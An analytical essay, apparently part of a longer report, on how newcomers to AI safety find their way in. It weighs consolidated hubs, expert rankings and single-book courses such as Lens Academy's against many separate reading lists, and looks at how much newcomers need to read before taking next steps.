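An experiment on student aid in the United States, where students have to complete a long form to get federal aid, did have a comparison group. For *The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (2012), Bettinger, Long, Oreopoulos and colleagues worked with the tax preparation company H&R Block and randomly assigned low-income families who came in for help with their taxes. In one group, staff helped the family fill in the form, using details from the tax return, and estimated how much aid they could get. Another group received the estimate and encouragement to apply, but no help with the form. Among high school seniors whose families got help with the form, 36% completed two years of college within three years, compared with 28%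 of those whose families got neither help nor an estimate. Giving families only the estimate and encouragement made no detectable difference.

That result does not show that calls work better than start pages, because the families who received only information also got it from a person, and it was tailored to them. A navigation call that ends with a set of links is more like what those families received than the help that worked. To offer something closer to that help, a navigator would have to stay on the line while the newcomer signs up for a course or fills in an application.

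The families in the experiment all had the same task, and money was available to everyone who qualified. But newcomers to AI safety often don't know what they need to do, and filling in a form well doesn't guarantee them a place. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether practical help would get more people to start a course than about whether it would get them into the field.

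## Would fewer guides, or one agreed starting point, help?

Consolidation means merging, replacing or ranking resources so that newcomers have fewer choices to make. A good case for it comes from a 2023 forum exchange between Peter Slattery, who had done a lot of movement building for effective altruism, and Linda Linsefors, who maintains the "lots of links" page. They were arguing about field-building (bringing people into a field and supporting them) and how volunteers should decide which projects to join. Neither was talking about reading lists, so this section extends their arguments to guides.

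### Should experts rank the options?

Linsefors meant to send Slattery a list of projects that wanted volunteers, but she pasted a link to a list of communities instead. He replied that 54 options was a lot and that he would like to know which were more promising. She acknowledged that the list of projects was long too.

Slattery wanted newcomers to be able to start from an expert's evaluation and think about which parts they agreed with, without having to become experts first. His examples were 80,000 Hours for careers and Giving What We Can for donations. He thought that without them, his own opinions on careers and donations would be worse, and most people would never compare the options.

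Linsefors said she would be very worried by a consensus on which projects matter most, because it would more likely be groupthink than wisdom. She thought it was a mistake to ask which projects are "generally considered good" instead of which are good. People who need funding are already tempted to choose work that looks good to others, and she thought this could lead to projects that do more harm than good. She wanted organisers to coordinate by getting to know one another and one another's projects.

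Slattery agreed that groupthink was a risk but expected the benefits of better information to outweigh it. He also thought a ranking would make groupthink easier to catch. If someone surveys researchers and publishes their ratings, everyone can see the shared opinion and argue with it. This is much harder when the opinion is spread across comments on dozens of forum posts.

Slattery's argument applies at least as well to reading lists, which newcomers are badly placed to judge. Linsefors's worry about harm is weaker for reading lists, because a poor introduction is easy to drop. But her worry about groupthink may be stronger, because people read introductions before they have opinions of their own.

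She doesn't seem to object to choosing on a newcomer's behalf, given the highlighted links in her own *Lots of links*. Those are one person's selection, and anyone can make a different one. She opposed a ranking that the whole field had agreed on. Published ratings that showed where researchers disagree would be a compromise that might satisfy both of them.

### Adding one more hub

Linsefors also pointed out that organisers were using several Slack and Discord groups, with no central one. She said she would support creating one if Slattery had a plan for avoiding the problem in the xkcd comic "Standards", where an attempt to replace 14 competing standards with a universal one results in 15 competing standards.

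AISafety.com, which brought several separate directories together, is a fair test of this objection. In at least one case, the hub took over from an older site. *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* announced a map with its own web address in 2023, and two years later *Map of AI Safety v2* presented a redesigned version as a page of AISafety.com. *AISafety.com resources for AI safety* also describes community members maintaining the hub's resources. The hub probably avoided the outcome in the comic because people who might have run competing directories could work on the shared one.

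Other people kept making and updating guides after the hub launched. Linsefors was still updating her page seven months later. The 2026 posts under the EA Forum's tag for AI safety resources include a careers navigator from March and two posts from August, a concept map for learning about AI risk and a reading list on "wise AI". In November, cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed programmes for people outside the usual academic and laboratory hiring routes, and it overlaps with AISafety.com's page on events and training. There might have been even more guides without the hub, but we can't observe how many.

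A small gap in an existing list can be enough to prompt another. Lizka compiled *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources* (2023) even though she knew of a close equivalent, AI Safety Support's Lots of Links page, and thought it was great. She made her own because readers couldn't comment on that page to add more links or share their reflections.

AISafety.com's volunteer page has more examples. The March 2026 copy of *Volunteer projects* has 38 entries, including AISafety.com, AISafety.info and a proposed AI Safety Information Hub. The hub would be a wiki for knowledge now scattered across private documents and forums, with open editing, reviewed pages and restricted access to anything sensitive. It is meant to improve coordination and funding decisions, so it wouldn't closely duplicate the other two. It was one of 16 projects on the page that nobody had taken on. Two active projects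 look more like the situation in the comic, since both collect AI safety writing into a single feed.

The objection is therefore right that a hub won't stop new lists from appearing, but too pessimistic about directories. A list of events or funders is mostly factual, so two people who keep separate ones lose little by merging them, whereas compilers of reading lists have more to disagree about.

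### No reading list is neutral

A LessWrong reader asked for basic resources for understanding the flood of AI posts on the front page. Someone replied that any answer would depend on a school of thought, and compared the question to asking a room full of Lutherans, Baptists and Methodists for the best introduction to interpreting the Bible. Their example was "List of Lethalities", an essay by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. One study guide listed it as an important resource, while the only review of it on LessWrong at the time called deep engagement with it a waste of time. The person replying agreed with the review and recommended learning how neural networks work before reading anything about risk, but called this an "extremely biased opinion".

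Two readers had a similar dispute in the comments on *Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*. One noted that nearly all the advice for people interested in aligning AI with human values was about AI, and suggested adding psychology books such as Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind*. The other answered that the field was far from needing a detailed account of human values, because it was still working out how to avoid deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals. They would recommend different books to a newcomer because they disagree about which problem comes first, and better editing of the list wouldn't settle that.

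This may explain why the guides compared earlier list many of the same courses but mostly different essays. People with opposing views about AI risk are much more likely to agree that a machine learning course is useful than to agree on which essay best explains the risk.

A single starting point would have a drawback too, if Akash is right that a popular curriculum gets people thinking alike. He recommended spending a few weeks on something different, such as studying one respected researcher's work in depth or writing down naive ideas for solving alignment. He still called the popular course a decent place to start, and suggested finishing it in one to four weeks instead of eight. His advice is compatible with a common starting point if people move on from it quickly.

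A test version of AISafety.info gave similar advice. It recommended the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, then suggested that people who take them explore other views, "to help avoid homogeneity in the field". Its example of another view was *The Most Important Century*, which is on both AISafety.info's long list and 80,000 Hours' short one, so a newcomer who follows this advice ends up reading what many other newcomers read.

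Neither Akash nor AISafety.info offers evidence that people who took the same course think more alike than people who didn't. The worry is plausible, and it matters more for future researchers, who are useful partly for having ideas that other people haven't had. Someone going into operations or communications loses much less by starting with the same texts as everyone else, and may gain from knowing what their colleagues have read.

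### A course built around one book

The course provider Lens Academy chose to teach one line of argument in depth rather than survey many. In March 2026, it argued that most material for newcomers touches on many topics and leaves people unable to explain why alignment is hard. While preparing its earlier course, *Navigating Superintelligence*, the team found very few clear resources for most of what it wanted to teach, and often the best introduction was a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

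Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* therefore announced a six-week course based on that book, with an AI tutor and a weekly group meeting. Anyone can join without applying. The team had two reasons to think the book worked on beginners. The person who ran a trial book club thought it had gone remarkably well, and several people who applied for AI Safety Quest's calls had said the book was one reason they were interested. This suggests that the book gets people interested, but it is little evidence of what they learn from it.

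Lens Academy also ran a seven-week pilot with 20 students, but it was finishing in March, before the one-book course began, so it seems to have tested the earlier course. The March post also includes no results, so the pilot can't be used as evidence for teaching from a single book.

The best evidence for the one-book design is a participant's account, *Reflections on Lens Academy*. The participant had expected a wide range of resources and wasn't sure at first whether a single book would feel restrictive. But each week's discussion built on the previous chapters, and the participant concluded that for newcomers "depth often matters more than breadth". The account also credits much else in the course, including exercises in recalling a chapter from memory, the AI tutor, and a partner who checked each week that the reading was done. Another participant, commenting on the launch post, called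 the book "table stakes" and said the real value was in the structure. The same structure might have worked just as well with five good essays. Both participants liked the course enough to praise it in public, and people who dropped out might judge it differently.

A course like this leaves out a lot. When Lens Academy advertised for a co-founder, it wrote that its teaching was "not a survey of all possible AI risks". It told anyone who already knew they would rather work on biosecurity, concentration of power or gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence to AI systems) that the job probably wasn't for them. The course does cover more than the technical argument, and the June enrolment notice, *Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, also lists AI governance and ways to contribute. In August the founder said the team would probably add more resources about the field's organisations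 and possible next steps, so even a course designed around one book was likely to get longer within a few months.

The whole field is unlikely to adopt this book as its starting point. Lens Academy hopes it will persuade enough readers to bring about a global pause in developing superintelligence, but acknowledges in its launch post that the book has done less to convince people already in the field. A strong point of view is an advantage in one course among several, because newcomers can tell what position the course takes. They will need another source to find out why many people in AI safety disagree with it.

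### Why short lists grow

In the forum thread from September 2026, the poster asked, "Where do you point newcomers who want to get involved in AI safety?" It got only a few replies, but some came from people who advise newcomers.

Someone who helped write AI Safety Quest's list described what tends to go wrong. A list has to be specific to help much, but a specific list gets very long. The compiler can instead filter it for each reader, but then has to allow for seniority, previous career, preferred roles, location, family and how convinced the reader is about AI risk. Most of the resources are things to read, which favours people who like reading. Somebody also has to review a lot of material to find the best, and then keep checking it as the field changes.

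AI Safety Quest chose a short list of stable, introductory resources and leaves readers to go deeper on their own. This solves most of the maintenance problem, because a good introduction goes out of date more slowly than a list of programmes with deadlines. An economist or a nurse won't learn what to do next from the list, but can get that advice on one of AI Safety Quest's calls.

Another person in the thread, who had coached newcomers, often sends the same links to most of them. Telling someone in person that a resource is great seems to help a little, and explaining why it suits somebody in their position seems to help more. Although compilers have a long list of things to filter for, the same links may still suit most newcomers if beginners need much the same introduction and only later need different advice. In that case a common short list would serve most people for the first few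 weeks. Compilers could also do part of what the coach does by writing a sentence beside each link about who it is for. Going by the experiments on choice overload, this would help undecided readers most.

No one who replied named one place where everyone should start. One commenter complained that there were already far too many links, and said that coaching exists largely to help people weed them out. Commenters also added new resources, including a field guide on LinkedIn and the emails that an organiser sends after events.

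### When to stop reading

Another option is to leave the lists alone and tell newcomers when they have read enough. An 80,000 Hours adviser who has spoken with hundreds of people about AI careers suggests a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening. The goal is to be able to talk to someone at an AI safety conference for 30 minutes and leave them thinking that you understand the core problems and a few possible solutions. That takes at least tentative views on how fast AI might progress, which problems are most pressing and which organisations have a sensible plan. At the adviser's suggested pace of half an hour a day, 24 hours of material takes about seven weeks. The adviser then suggests looking for a specialism and trying small projects that fit into a weekend or a few evenings.

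With a goal like this, the choice of list matters much less. Several lists could prepare a newcomer for the conversation, and anyone who can already hold it doesn't need to finish the list. The goal still isn't neutral between schools of thought. The adviser warns that MIRI and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, might expect different answers from a strong applicant. Newcomers also need someone to talk to, and those who know nobody in the field could practise on a navigation call or in a local group.

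The adviser reports that almost everyone they advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. We would also need to know how many people followed the steps and did not find work. The adviser acknowledges that research jobs need much more preparation.

Hobbhahn's *AI safety starter pack* allows two to three hours a week for a year, or about three months for people who already know machine learning. The full year comes to 100 to 150 hours, several times the adviser's figure. The two estimates don't really conflict, because Hobbhahn was aiming at a good understanding of the whole field, mainly for people who want to do technical work.

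He was more concerned about people who never start. His own biggest obstacles had been psychological. He felt he should study AI safety properly, with a clear mind and full attention, so he kept putting it off. He told readers not to overload themselves, and wanted them to feel that doing some of what he listed would be fine. One reader replied that he had summarised all their hesitations, and that they now had a clearer idea of what to do next.

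Hobbhahn recommended the AGI Safety Fundamentals programme to anyone who wanted to do only one thing. A reader later reported that the link was broken and the website seemed to be down, and someone else guessed the new address. If every guide sent newcomers to one agreed starting point, a failure like this would affect all of them at once, though adding a second recommendation would be an easy safeguard.

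Other advice puts even less weight on reading. In *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)*, Madeleine L (2026) collected suggestions, mostly from one-to-one meetings at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. She sums them up by quoting someone she met: "Do things. Ideally with other people." The reasoning is that newcomers need to form views and then correct them quickly, and other people speed this up. Akash recommended nearly the opposite order for would-be researchers, with a week or two of research alone before other people's ideas influence them. That may be better for someone who works well independently, but someone who keeps putting off the reading would probably do better with a partner who expects it done by a set date.
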